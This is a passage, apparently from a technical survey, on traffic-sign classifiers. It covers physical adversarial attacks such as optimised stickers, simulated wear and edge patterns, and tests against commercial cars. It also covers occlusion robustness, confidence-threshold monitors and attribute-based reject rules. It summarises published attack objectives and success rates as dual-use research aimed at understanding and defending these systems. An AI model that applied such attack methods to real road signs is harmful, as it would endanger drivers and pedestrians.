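Robust physical perturbations add an optimised pattern to the choice of position. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* formulates the search as finding the change δ that minimises

λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*).

M is a mask that is one where the attacker may put a sticker and zero elsewhere. It keeps the change on the sign, since the attacker cannot control the background, and the attacker can shape it like graffiti. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. In the last term, f is the classifier, y* is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that class.

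The images x_i are real photographs of the sign from different viewpoints, together with artificially cropped, brightened or distorted versions. The function T_i moves the sticker in the same way as the sign, so it turns when the sign turns. Averaging the loss over all images favours a pattern that works in most of them.

NPS is the non-printability score. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the colour's distances from all the colours a printer can produce. This product is zero if the printer can produce the colour exactly and large if no printable colour is close. The score is the sum of these products.

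Eykholt and colleagues found the position of the mask in a separate step. They first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, but used a penalty that concentrated them in a few places, where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then put sticker-shaped masks there and computed the pattern again.

For the laboratory test, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier had recognised the clean sign from the same position. Black and white blocks on a real stop sign produced the intended "speed limit 45" in all 15 positions, while stickers spelling "love" and "hate" did so in 10. In the road test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth video frame. This test gave the 84.8% success rate mentioned earlier.

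A second classifier, trained on GTSRB with American stop signs in place of the German ones, classified an attacked stop sign as "speed limit 80" in 12 of the 15 laboratory positions and 87.5% of the road frames. In 10 of those 12 positions, it gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.86. A system that rejects only uncertain predictions would have accepted most of these errors. The results also suggest that the stickers do more than cover parts of the sign, because hiding part of a stop sign would not by itself lead so consistently to one chosen speed limit.

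Lu, Sibai and colleagues soon questioned whether the result applied to cars. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they ran two common object detectors on the published images and videos: YOLO, which predicts boxes and labels together from a grid laid over the image, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes and then classifies their contents. Both detectors found every attacked stop sign in the published images. In the videos they detected the attacked signs about as well as normal ones, although Lu and colleagues give only example frames and videos as evidence, without detection rates.

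Lu and colleagues explain the result by how Eykholt's team prepared the images. The team cropped each sign closely and scaled it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. An attacker also has to alter fewer pixels at this low resolution. YOLO, a detector, bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels and on the scene around the sign. A detector's boxes are also inaccurate, so the sticker appears in a slightly different place in each one. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

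Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack classifiers. They repeated the test with partly random crops. The first classifier then gave the intended wrong class in 70% of cases and some wrong class in 90%. The second gave the intended wrong class in 60% and some wrong class in 100%. Inaccurate boxes therefore make it harder to obtain a particular class but rarely restore the correct one. Eykholt and colleagues also cite follow-up work in which an improved version of their method misled YOLO itself.

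Both sides were partly right, because a detector can be vulnerable to stickers made for it and still ignore those made for a different system. Lu and colleagues tested stickers optimised for other networks, so they measured whether the attack transferred to detectors, and it did not. Their YOLO model was also trained on MS-COCO, a general image collection whose only road sign is the stop sign, so it could not output "speed limit 45".

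The size of the target network probably matters too. Eykholt's stickers fooled a small network in most frames, but RP2 caused no errors on the stop sign in Bayzidi and colleagues' road test, where the networks were much deeper and received images of 299 by 299 pixels.

### Recent attacks that resemble wear or edging

Conspicuous stickers may not stay on a sign for long, because someone will report or remove them. Two attacks from 2025 are designed to attract less attention.

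To simulate wear, Irshad and colleagues trained an image generator on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator takes an image of a clean sign and a list of numbers called a damage code, and produces the same sign with cracks, rust, fading or dirt. To attack a classifier, software starts with a random code and tries 30 variations of it. It keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class, then allows larger variations in the next round. The search stops when the predicted class changes or after 15 rounds. The attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights.

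They attacked eight networks on each of two sets of signs. On average, the attack succeeded for 91.4% of the images in the first set and 93.3% in the second, which consisted of high-quality GTSRB images. Images made for one network succeeded less often on the others, with average rates of 45% to 64% on the first set and 28% to 41% on the second, depending on the original network. Thirty-two people rated the realism of the images from 1 to 5 and gave the simulated wear an average of 3.66, compared with 4.17 for real signs.

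The classifier trained without any added damage misread about one in ten signs with real damage, while optimised wear changed the class of about nine signs in ten. This is only a rough comparison, because the images and perhaps the networks differ, but it agrees with the linear example. The success rates for optimised wear apply to someone who prints or paints the computed damage. Ordinary weathering is not optimised to mislead a classifier, although Irshad and colleagues describe their perturbations as emerging gradually over time.

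It is also unclear how many of the attacked signs a driver could still read. Irshad and colleagues set the maximum strength of the damage so that about 98% of attacks would succeed. They did not test legibility, and their volunteers judged only realism. If the generator has erased a digit or made it look like another, the network's error is no more surprising than a person's would be. Irshad and colleagues also printed attacked 50 km/h signs and photographed them indoors and outdoors. The pictures show misclassifications at different distances and angles, but not how often the attacks succeeded.

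Defences only partly helped. Retraining ResNet-18 with simulated wear on half of its training images raised its accuracy under attack from 4.6% to 50.7% on the first set and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the second. A purifier that repairs images with a generative model reached 52.5% and 48.5%, but on the GTSRB images it reduced accuracy on clean signs from 99.7% to 86.4%.

The other attack leaves digits and symbols uncovered. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) restricts the change to a narrow ring along the edge of the sign. The ring is 4% as wide as the image and covers less than 10% of its pixels on average. A generator network designs the pattern and is penalised if the colours or textures differ too much from those around them. It is also trained with rotated, resized, brightened and darkened versions of its output, so that the pattern is more likely to survive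 printing.

In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese signs, the attack's best success rates ranged from 80.1% for ResNet-50 to 92.0% for MobileNet. The digits and symbols remained visible, so an effective attack does not always have to cover important features. Small changes at the edge can cause a misclassification when an attacker has optimised them for the network.

The physical test was less demanding. Ji and colleagues printed the attacked signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs before classification. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the network it was designed for and in 43.3% to 51.7% against three others, with less success at greater distances. A sign that fills the width of an A4 page looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 60-centimetre road sign does at a little over 4 metres. At that distance, a moving car has almost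 passed the sign, and its system has normally classified it already.

### Tests on cars

Laboratory classifiers receive a cropped image and return a class, and researchers can query them as often as they like. The software in a commercial car is usually secret, and the driver sees only the final result.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tested whether an attack could succeed under these conditions. They concentrated on speed limits because most commercial systems of the time could not recognise other signs. They trained two classifiers of their own on the speed-limit images in GTSRB, then computed signs to mislead them, hoping that some would also mislead the car.

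Morgulis and colleagues extended an earlier procedure by Sitawarin and colleagues. Software shrinks a high-quality picture of a sign to the classifier's input size, computes a change within the outline of the sign, enlarges that change and adds it to the original picture for printing. Morgulis and colleagues applied 32 new random distortions at each of 3,000 optimisation steps, which exposed each pattern to 96,000 variations in angle, size and brightness. They also restricted the changes to shades of grey, which look more like sun damage than coloured spots do.

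The researchers initially expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on an unknown system, but in road tests they found signs that consistently misled the commercial system. An attacker therefore does not need access to a car's software. The researchers used complete printed signs, which take more effort to install than a few stickers, and success against one car does not show how common the weakness is.

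Wang and colleagues made that wider comparison in the study of four car models described earlier, where 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car had no effect. Some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular car, but this success did not carry over to other cars. The two studies are therefore compatible. Attacks on commercial cars are possible, but success against one model is poor evidence that an attack will work on another.

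How much a car's memory of detected signs hinders an attack depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Suppose an attack succeeds in each video frame with probability p, the frames are independent, and the system remembers anything it has detected once. Over n frames, the chances of success are

p^n for hiding a real sign,

1 − (1 − p)^n for making a false sign appear.

With p = 50% and five frames, the attacker hides the real sign in 3.1% of attempts but makes a false one appear in 96.9%. The difference of 93.8 percentage points matches the gap in Wang and colleagues' example. They also warn that success rates for the recognition model alone can differ from those for the whole system by about 50 points. Here, the model's rate of 50% is 47 points away from both results.

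Neighbouring frames from a real drive show nearly the same view, so they are not independent. An attack that works in one will often work in the next, and hiding a sign is therefore easier than the formula suggests. The formula is still useful for interpreting older results. If a system remembered every correct reading, and Eykholt's stickers misled it in 84.8% of independent frames, they would mislead it in ten frames in a row only about 19% of the time.

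### Noise, ordinary modifications and crafted attacks compared

The table compares the three kinds of manipulation. The middle column includes ordinary stickers that someone deliberately put on a digit, unless they used a computer to find the position.

| | Adversarial noise | Ordinary physical modification | Crafted physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area changed | Most or all of the image | From a small spot to the whole sign | Usually part of the sign, such as a ring covering under 10% of the image or stickers on about 20% of the sign |
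| Size of change at each pixel | Small, often 4 to 16 of 255 brightness levels | Small for light dirt, large for paint or stickers | Usually large, within the range of printable colours |
| Visibility to people | Usually invisible | Usually visible but familiar | Visible, though it may resemble graffiti, wear or edging |
| Persistence across frames | Normally made for one image, so the attacker must alter each frame | Present in every frame until someone cleans or replaces the sign | Present in every frame, but its effect varies with distance and angle |
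| Knowledge needed | The network's gradients or a substitute network, and access to the image data | None | The network's gradients or outputs, or a substitute network, and access to the sign |
| Usual effect on the class | Changes it, often to one the attacker has chosen | Leaves it unchanged unless the distinguishing part is hidden | Changes it in most tests on the target network, less often on other networks and seldom on commercial cars |

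## Why a network still predicts the same class when part of a sign is hidden

A network can still predict the same class when part of a sign is hidden because each logit is the sum of contributions from many image features, and a class that loses one of them can still have the highest logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, which do not show how much of the evidence is missing. Training strengthens the effect because developers often include partly covered objects in the training data, and the last layers give little weight to features that do not help separate the classes. How much can be hidden before the prediction changes depends on the sign.

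### Two invented signs

Suppose that a stop sign gets its logit from three features: 4 from the octagonal outline, 3 from the red surface and 5 from the lettering, which makes 12. One rival class has a logit of 3, and the other 41 classes have 0. The probability of "stop" is then

e^12 / (e^12 + e^3 + 41) ≈ 0.9996.

If snow hides the lettering, the logit falls to 7 and the probability to

e^7 / (e^7 + e^3 + 41) ≈ 0.95.

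The class has lost five twelfths of its evidence, but its probability has dropped by only about five percentage points.

Suppose the network also gives the correct class a logit of 12 for an 80 km/h sign. The seven other speed limits get 7 each, because their signs share the ring, the white background and the final 0. The remaining 35 classes get 0. If damage to the 8 lowers the correct class's logit to 8.5, the network still predicts "80", but with a much lower probability. The table gives the results for both invented signs.

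| Invented sign | Logit of the correct class | Highest rival logit | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, intact | 12 | 3 | above 0.999 |
| Stop, lettering hidden | 7 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Stop, lettering hidden and red faded | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 80, intact | 12 | 7 (seven classes) | 0.95 |
| 80, with a damaged 8 | 8.5 | 7 (seven classes) | 0.39 |

The probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that "stop" loses must go to the other 42 known classes, and there is almost no evidence for them here. Without the lettering, the term for "stop" is still about 1,097, while the terms for all 42 other classes add up to about 61. For the damaged 80 sign, the term for "80" is about 4,915 and the others add up to about 7,711. The probability therefore depends much more on how well the remaining evidence fits other signs than on how complete that evidence is.

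### Redundant features in real images

Experiments on ordinary photographs suggest that such redundancy is common. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides images into patches and searches for the smallest sets of patches that are each enough for a confident classification. A typical image had about two such sets with no patch in common, and about five if two sets could share one patch. If an image has two separate sets, a sticker that covers part of one can leave the other complete.

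*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which the network could classify the object from a small patch alone, yet removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence. A heat map that highlights the lettering of a stop sign therefore does not show that the prediction depends on the lettering.

Some of the redundant evidence means nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), networks trained on CIFAR-10 still made confident predictions after the researchers masked 95% of each image, although people could not make out anything meaningful in the rest. A network can therefore make a confident prediction without any of the parts that a person would look for. Because a search method selected the visible pixels, the result does not show how a network responds to mud in a random place.

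The sticker tests by Bayzidi and colleagues fit this account for traffic signs. The stop sign, which has a unique outline, was the most robust, and the 30 km/h sign was the most sensitive.

### Training on covered objects

Developers often deliberately train networks to compensate for hidden parts of an image. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes one method, random erasing, which alters each training image with a probability of one half. It fills a rectangle of random shape and position, covering 2% to 40% of the image, with random pixel values. In a 48 by 48 pixel picture of a sign, that is between 46 and about 920 pixels. The label stays the same, so training rewards the network for finding the right class from what remains visible. The method lowered one large network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.80% to 3.08%, and Zhong and colleagues report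 that it also gave much better results when they covered parts of the test images.

Training with random erasing should ideally make a network confident about a stop sign with its centre covered, but not about an 80 sign with its 8 fully covered. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. A stop sign with an erased centre is still recognisable, so the loss is lowest if the network remains confident. An 80 sign with its 8 fully erased looks like a 30 or a 50 with its first digit erased, and those images have other labels. For a group of indistinguishable images, the average loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability equal to its share of the group, which means low confidence for the covered 80. A real network may not behave this way, for instance because it has learned to recognise individual training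 signs from their backgrounds.

A network compensates less well for hidden parts when it is trained only on fully visible signs. Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, had volunteers take 5,746 photographs of visible and partly covered signs in real streets, and used the 12 most common types of sign. They trained a YOLO11x network on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. It classified 95% of visible signs correctly but only 64% of partly covered ones, and did worst when more than 50% to 60% of the sign was hidden. Two other networks trained on visible signs classified 56% and 52% of partly covered signs correctly.

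After training on photographs of both kinds, a small custom network reached 96% accuracy and a VGG16 network 99%. It is unclear whether all the test images behind these two figures showed covered signs, and both networks differ from the YOLO11x model, so the gain from the training images alone is uncertain. Training on pictures of visible signs with squares and stripes pasted over them worked less well, with accuracies between 55% and 82% on real covered signs. Simple artificial coverings, like those in random erasing, may therefore only partly prepare a network for real branches and posters.

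The selection of signs also makes compensating for hidden parts look easier than it is. The only speed limit in the test is 40 km/h, and no other class has the same ring and background, so a network can identify that sign even when both digits are hidden.

### What the last layers discard

The last layer computes the logit of a class by multiplying each feature value by that class's weight for the feature and adding the results. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that many of these weights are close to zero, because a feature that identifies one class is often irrelevant to another. A patch of mud on a stop sign might activate features that matter for some other sign. If the "stop" weights for those features are near zero, the mud's own appearance hardly affects the "stop" logit, and the mud lowers it mainly by covering the octagon, the colour or the lettering.

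In an example from one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for 40 images that belonged to the class and 8.14 for 40 images of unknown objects that the network had confidently put in it. These averages are too close to distinguish the two groups reliably, but the feature values before weighting looked quite different. A score that compares the features with the class average both before and after weighting gave 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones. The network's second-last layer may therefore still contain signs of something unfamiliar even when the logits look normal. However, the unknown images showed entirely different objects, and a damaged sign differs much less from the class average.

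Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much can disappear between image and logits. They built a network whose computation can run backwards. It converts an image into the same amount of numbers, uses the first few as logits, z_s, and leaves the rest, z_n, unused in the classification. They then took z_s from one image and z_n from another and ran the network in reverse:

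x_new = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities therefore stayed the same while the visible object changed. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the reversible design was not the cause of the effect.

The paper calls it excessive invariance when the output stays the same despite a change that matters for the task. Adversarial noise exploits the opposite weakness, excessive sensitivity, in which the output changes although the object has not. The paper's images were constructed to leave every logit unchanged, so they show what is possible in principle, but ordinary wear is not selected for that effect. In the invented stop sign example, hiding the lettering lowers the logit by 5.

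Jacobsen and colleagues regard cross-entropy training as a major cause. If y is the class and I is the information that one quantity gives about another, then

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Training increases the first term on the right, the information about the class in the logits, but doesn't force the network to move all the class information there from the second term. For the invented stop sign, the loss is about 0.054 without the lettering and 0.0004 with it, so once the network has learned the outline and the colour, learning the letters as well reduces the loss only slightly. The proposed remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the class from z_n, and to train the network to make that impossible, which pushes class information into the logits.

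Defences against noise may make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small noise were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Such training trains the network to keep the same prediction after any small change, even one that alters the true class. This remains a conjecture for signs, but it is a reason to test classifiers trained this way on altered digits as well as on noise.

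Software that processes the network's output can also compensate for a hidden part. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a sign reader that stores the last five classifications of each sign. Once a class has appeared at least three times with high enough average confidence, the reader locks it in and changes it only on strong contrary evidence. It never locks in "unknown". The method raised accuracy on video from 64.75% to 75.33%, largely because it smooths over frames with blur or a passing obstruction. It can also smooth over the few frames in which damage to the sign made the network less confident.

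### What a confidence threshold can catch

The simplest monitor rejects a prediction when its probability is below a fixed threshold. At 0.9, this monitor would accept the invented stop sign without its lettering and reject the 80 sign with the damaged 8. A higher threshold would not help much, because the covered stop sign has a probability of 0.947 and the intact 80 sign 0.955. Since real signs vary, a threshold high enough to reject the covered stop sign would also reject many intact speed limit signs.

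Better calibration does not solve this. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.9 are correct. Nearly every red octagonal sign without legible letters is a stop sign, so the classifier is right to predict "stop" for the covered sign, and a calibrated one should give that class a probability close to one. The common correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by the same number before softmax. Dividing by 2 would lower the probability to 0.42 for the covered stop sign and 0.60 for the intact 80 sign. This would separate the two more clearly, but both values would be far too low as estimates of how often the class is right.

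A monitor could use the largest logit instead of the probability. In the invented examples, a threshold of 10 would accept both intact signs, which have logits of 12, and reject both altered ones, which have logits of 7 and 8.5. With real images, however, Rabinowitz and colleagues note that smaller versions of an object often have smaller logits, so the threshold would also reject intact signs in the distance.

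*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attributes to Dietterich and Guyer the hypothesis that many scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, covering part of an object can cause a false alarm, because the object still belongs to a known class. This alarm would be useful in a system that monitors for altered signs, but the score alone would not distinguish a covered stop sign from an unknown sign or a blurred one.

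High confidence also occurs on images that contain no known class at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of network. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of all inputs into regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function, f(x) = Vx + a. If one multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α, it eventually stays in a single region. The difference between the logits of classes k and l is then

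α (v_k − v_l)·x + a_k − a_l,

where v_k and v_l are the rows of V for the two classes. This difference grows in proportion to α, so for almost every x the probability of one class approaches one. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, and neither can a reject option that relies on the classifier's output.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on valid images. A network trained to recognize house numbers had an average confidence of 0.98 on its own test images and 0.73 on photographs of animals and vehicles. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the house numbers would also have accepted 35% of these photographs.

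Adding noise images to the training data and penalising any confident prediction on them, or on slightly altered versions of them, lowered average confidence on the animals and vehicles to 0.44. The benefit was smaller for images that resembled the training data. In a network for handwritten digits, average confidence on handwritten letters fell from 0.82 to 0.75. A sign with a damaged digit is probably closer to the handwritten letters than to the animals and vehicles.

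*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents the runaway confidence described in the theorem. The network predicts this extra class for inputs far from the training data. A stop sign with tape across it is close to the training data, so the guarantee does not cover it.

A 2026 study tested a traffic sign recognition system by Mishra and colleagues that has a fixed list of 41 classes. On signs outside those classes, the system's main failure was to assign a wrong class with high confidence. Finding the signs in the image was less of a problem.

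Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, covered parts of 30 British signs and asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that can describe images, what each sign meant. They used four ways of prompting and seven levels of visibility. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference description. The share of answers scoring above 7 was 60% with the whole sign visible, 28% with half of it visible and below 8% with 30% visible. Scores also depended on which part was covered. They fell more slowly when the covering extended upward from the bottom edge than when it was a randomly placed block, which the researchers explain by the text and symbols in the upper part of the signs.

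A second, stricter check tested only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Of the answers that had scored above 7, about 22% failed this check when the sign was fully visible, compared with 54% to 63% when 30% or less was visible. The percentages for these low visibility levels are based on only 37 to 66 answers each. A language model made both judgements, and neither measures GPT-4o's own confidence. Still, the results suggest that a plausible answer is weaker evidence of a correct reading when most of the sign is hidden.

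### When compensation helps and when it does harm

There is a good case for letting a network compensate for the hidden part of a sign, since a driver wants the car to stop at a stop sign even when the sign is dirty. Zhong and colleagues treat recognizing an object from its overall structure as a mark of a strong classifier. The classifier that Irshad and colleagues tested on real damaged signs was right about 90% of the time, so a monitor that rejected all of those signs would have discarded about nine correct readings for each error it prevented.

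This argument is convincing when the evidence is redundant, as on a stop sign, which can be identified by its outline alone. It fails when only a single digit distinguishes one class from another. An 80 sign without its 8 fits six speed limits equally well, so a guess would be right one time in six if all six were equally common. It is therefore useful to check which other classes fit the visible part of any altered sign.

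An unnoticed alteration does the most harm when the network misclassifies the sign and the car acts on the error, for example by reading a worn 30 as an 80. It can also do harm when the predicted class is right. Road workers sometimes cover or cross out a speed limit sign that is temporarily not in force, and a network that still recognizes the sign would report a limit that does not apply.

Losing part of the evidence also makes the prediction easier for further disturbances, such as rain, blur or an attacker's noise, to change. In the example, the stop sign class outscores its rival by 9 when the sign is intact, by 4 without the lettering, and by 1 when the colour is lost too. If the system never reports the damage, the road authority may not learn that the sign needs cleaning or replacing.

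A system can use the predicted class and also report the alteration. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a separate classifier that sorts each sign into one of five levels of occlusion, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%. The classifier's purpose is to exclude hidden signs from performance tests, but a car could also use it while driving. The car could stop at the covered stop sign and record that part of it is hidden. For the damaged 80, it could discard the reading and rely on a map or the previous limit. The percentage alone would not be enough for this decision, because the hidden quarter of a sign may be part of its rim or the only digit that distinguishes it from other signs.

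### How far the 2020 paper demonstrated compensation

Kronenberger and Haselhoff state that the network compensates for changes to the real object, but they give no source for this and did not measure it. In their experiments, they use GTSRB and artificial signs with recombined colours, shapes and symbols, and measure how often the class and the attributes are right and how often the system rejects a prediction. They did not damage any signs for the test, evaluate damaged signs separately or report how the class probability changes when part of a sign is missing.

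The paper's one relevant example is an 80 km/h sign for which the classifier output "80" while the attribute part did not report an 8. Compensation could explain this, but so could an error in the attribute part, which gave wrong results for 10% to 15% of the test data, depending on the model, and may have overlooked a legible digit. The paper does not describe the example in enough detail to tell which explanation is right, and it does not give the probability of "80".

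Later experiments on ordinary damage support Kronenberger and Haselhoff's observation that the network often still predicts the same class, but give less direct support to the conclusion that the damage is therefore hard to notice. Bayzidi and colleagues, Irshad and colleagues and Gimaletdinova and colleagues measured accuracy on covered or damaged signs, not how often a threshold on the probability would have caught the alteration. The softmax calculation suggests that such a threshold would miss many damaged stop signs but catch more of the damaged speed limit signs. A plain threshold therefore has a fair chance of working on Kronenberger and Haselhoff's example, an 80 sign without its 8.

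## Checking a prediction against recognised attributes

Kronenberger and Haselhoff's classifier outputs a class and a list of the attributes it has recognised. A fixed rule determines which classes this list supports, and the system accepts the predicted class only if the list supports that class and no other. The comparison is most informative when errors in the two outputs are independent, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether the network computes one output from the other.

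### One probability, two factorisations

Let x be the image, y the class and z = (z_1, …, z_n) the attributes, where z_i is 1 if attribute i is present and 0 if it is absent. A model with both outputs estimates the joint distribution p(y, z | x), the probability that the image shows this class together with these attributes. The product rule of probability allows two factorisations:

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | y, x)

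p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x).

In the first expression, the network predicts the class from the image and then predicts the attributes from the image and the class. In the second, it predicts the attributes first and uses them to predict the class. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but they lead to different networks because each factor becomes a part of the network with its own inputs and errors.

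The attributes can also depend on one another. The chain p(z | x) = Π_i p(z_i | z_1, …, z_{i−1}, x) lets the network use the attributes it has already found, for example the colour red when it decides whether the sign is an octagon. With the simpler product Π_i p(z_i | x), the network finds each attribute in the image separately. Combining the two orders with these two treatments of the attributes gives four models. Kronenberger and Haselhoff added a fifth model, which has none of these links, and a reference network that predicts only the class.

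| Model | Inputs for the class | Inputs for each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| M-REF (reference) | Image | No attributes |
| M-FI (fully independent) | Image | Image |
| M-IACD | Image | Image and class |
| M-DACD | Image | Image, class and other attributes |
| M-CDIA | Image and attributes | Image |
| M-CDDA | Image and attributes | Image and other attributes |

### Attributes, layers and synthetic signs

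The network predicts four kinds of attributes: colours after the second convolution layer, shapes after the third, and numbers and symbols after the fourth. A filter in an early layer covers only a few pixels, which is enough to identify a colour. A digit or a bicycle symbol is made up of many edges, and only later layers combine information from a large enough area to recognise it.

GTSRB alone is poorly suited to teaching a network to recognise attributes separately. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, calculated which sign attributes occur together in it. The most strongly correlated pairs included the square shape and yellow, as well as the octagonal shape and the word "stop", which are correlated because both appear only on the stop sign. A network could learn to report an octagon whenever it detects the word "stop"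 without lowering its test score.

Kronenberger and Haselhoff added synthetic signs with recombined colours, shapes and symbols, which make up about 39% of their data. If the word "stop" sometimes appears on signs that aren't octagons, a classifier can no longer infer the shape from the letters.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that training on more combinations of attributes makes a network's output for one attribute depend less on the others. The researchers compared images that share one attribute but differ in others, and measured how far the output for the shared attribute could vary. When the training data contained half of the available combinations, the variation was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for artificial scenes of triangles and squares, and 0.14 for photographs of birds and everyday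 objects.

Correlations between attributes may not have to disappear completely. Heidemann and colleagues varied how often two solid shapes, a torus and an icosphere, appeared together in artificial scenes. The network recognised both well until the correlation reached about 0.9, and then began to fail on the icosphere. With less training data, it failed at lower correlations.

### The reject rule

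The rule uses necessary and sufficient attributes. The 8 is necessary for the class "80", because the network must recognise it if that class is right. The round shape, the red and white colours, the 8 and the 0 are together sufficient, because no other class has this combination. The system forms the set Ŷ of all classes whose sufficient attributes it has all recognised, and compares this set with the predicted class ŷ. The four possible results match the values of a logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap published in 1977 for handling incomplete and contradictory information.

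| Case | Classes that the attributes support | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| True | The predicted class alone | Accept |
| Both | At least two classes | Reject |
| False | Only a class other than the predicted one | Reject |
| None | No class | Reject |

Kronenberger and Haselhoff illustrate three outcomes. In the first, the class output is "speed limit 80" and the attributes are round, red and white, 8 and 0. These support only "80", so the system accepts the prediction. In the second, the 8 of the 80 sign is missing from the attribute output. The remaining attributes are not sufficient for any class, so Ŷ is empty and the system rejects the prediction under "None". In the third, the sign is triangular and the network predicts a bicycle lane. The attributes include a bicycle and the symbol for an uneven surface, so they support both "bicycle lane" and "bumpy road". The system rejects the prediction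 under "Both" because the evidence supports the two classes equally well.

The rule must also take account of absent attributes, as an intact 120 km/h sign shows. Suppose the list records only which digits occur. The digits 1, 2 and 0 include all the digits on a 20 sign and all those on a 100 sign. A rule that checked only for present attributes would find three supported classes (20, 100 and 120) and reject every intact 120 sign. The condition for "20" must therefore include the absence of a 1.

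The check can miss damage that leaves a sign with the attributes of another class. If someone covers the 1 on a 120 sign, the remaining attributes are exactly those of a 20 sign. If the class output remains "120", it conflicts with these attributes and the rule marks the case "False". If the class output also changes to "20", the two outputs agree and the system accepts a wrong limit. Similarly, a speed limit sign that has lost all its digits has the attributes of the German "no vehicles" sign, a white disc with a red ring. The example of the 80 sign is more favourable to the method because no sign in GTSRB consists of a ring and a single 0.

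Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, looked for such weak points systematically. They extended Kronenberger and Haselhoff's attributes to a list of 43 and counted how many differ between any two classes. The yield sign, an empty triangle, differed from most warning signs in only one attribute, the symbol. They then replaced "triangular" with two attributes, one for triangles pointing up and one for triangles pointing down, which raised the difference to three. Losing one or two attributes can then no longer turn most warning signs into a yield sign. But the speed limits 120 and 20 still differ only in the digit 1. An attribute for the number of digits would separate them further.

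Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, encountered this error in practice. They trained a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts attributes and then computes the class from those attributes alone. The model detected the white surface, red border and triangle of one roadwork sign but missed the construction symbol, and therefore output "yield". The class and the attributes agreed, so comparing them could not have revealed the mistake. In Kronenberger and Haselhoff's models, the class output also uses the image, so the class could have remained "roadwork" and triggered a rejection.

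### Accuracy with and without rejection

The table gives Kronenberger and Haselhoff's results in per cent. The last two columns apply when the system is allowed to reject predictions, and the accuracy in the fourth column covers only the predictions it accepted.

| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy after rejection | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-REF | 92.20 | – | – | – |
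| M-DACD | 92.03 | 89.85 | 95.29 | 10.15 |
| M-IACD | 90.75 | 87.36 | 95.33 | 12.64 |
| M-FI | 92.34 | 84.95 | 98.14 | 15.05 |
| M-CDDA | 97.86 | 89.78 | 99.27 | 10.22 |
| M-CDIA | 98.04 | 88.28 | 99.35 | 11.72 |

Even without rejection, the two models that use the attributes to predict the class made far fewer errors than the reference network. The two that use the class to predict the attributes did slightly worse than the reference. Rejection improved every model, and the fully independent one gained the most, at 5.8 percentage points. But M-CDIA was almost as accurate on all signs (98.04%) as the fully independent model was on the 85% of signs it accepted (98.14%). Feeding the attributes into the classifier would therefore help more than adding the reject rule to an independent one.

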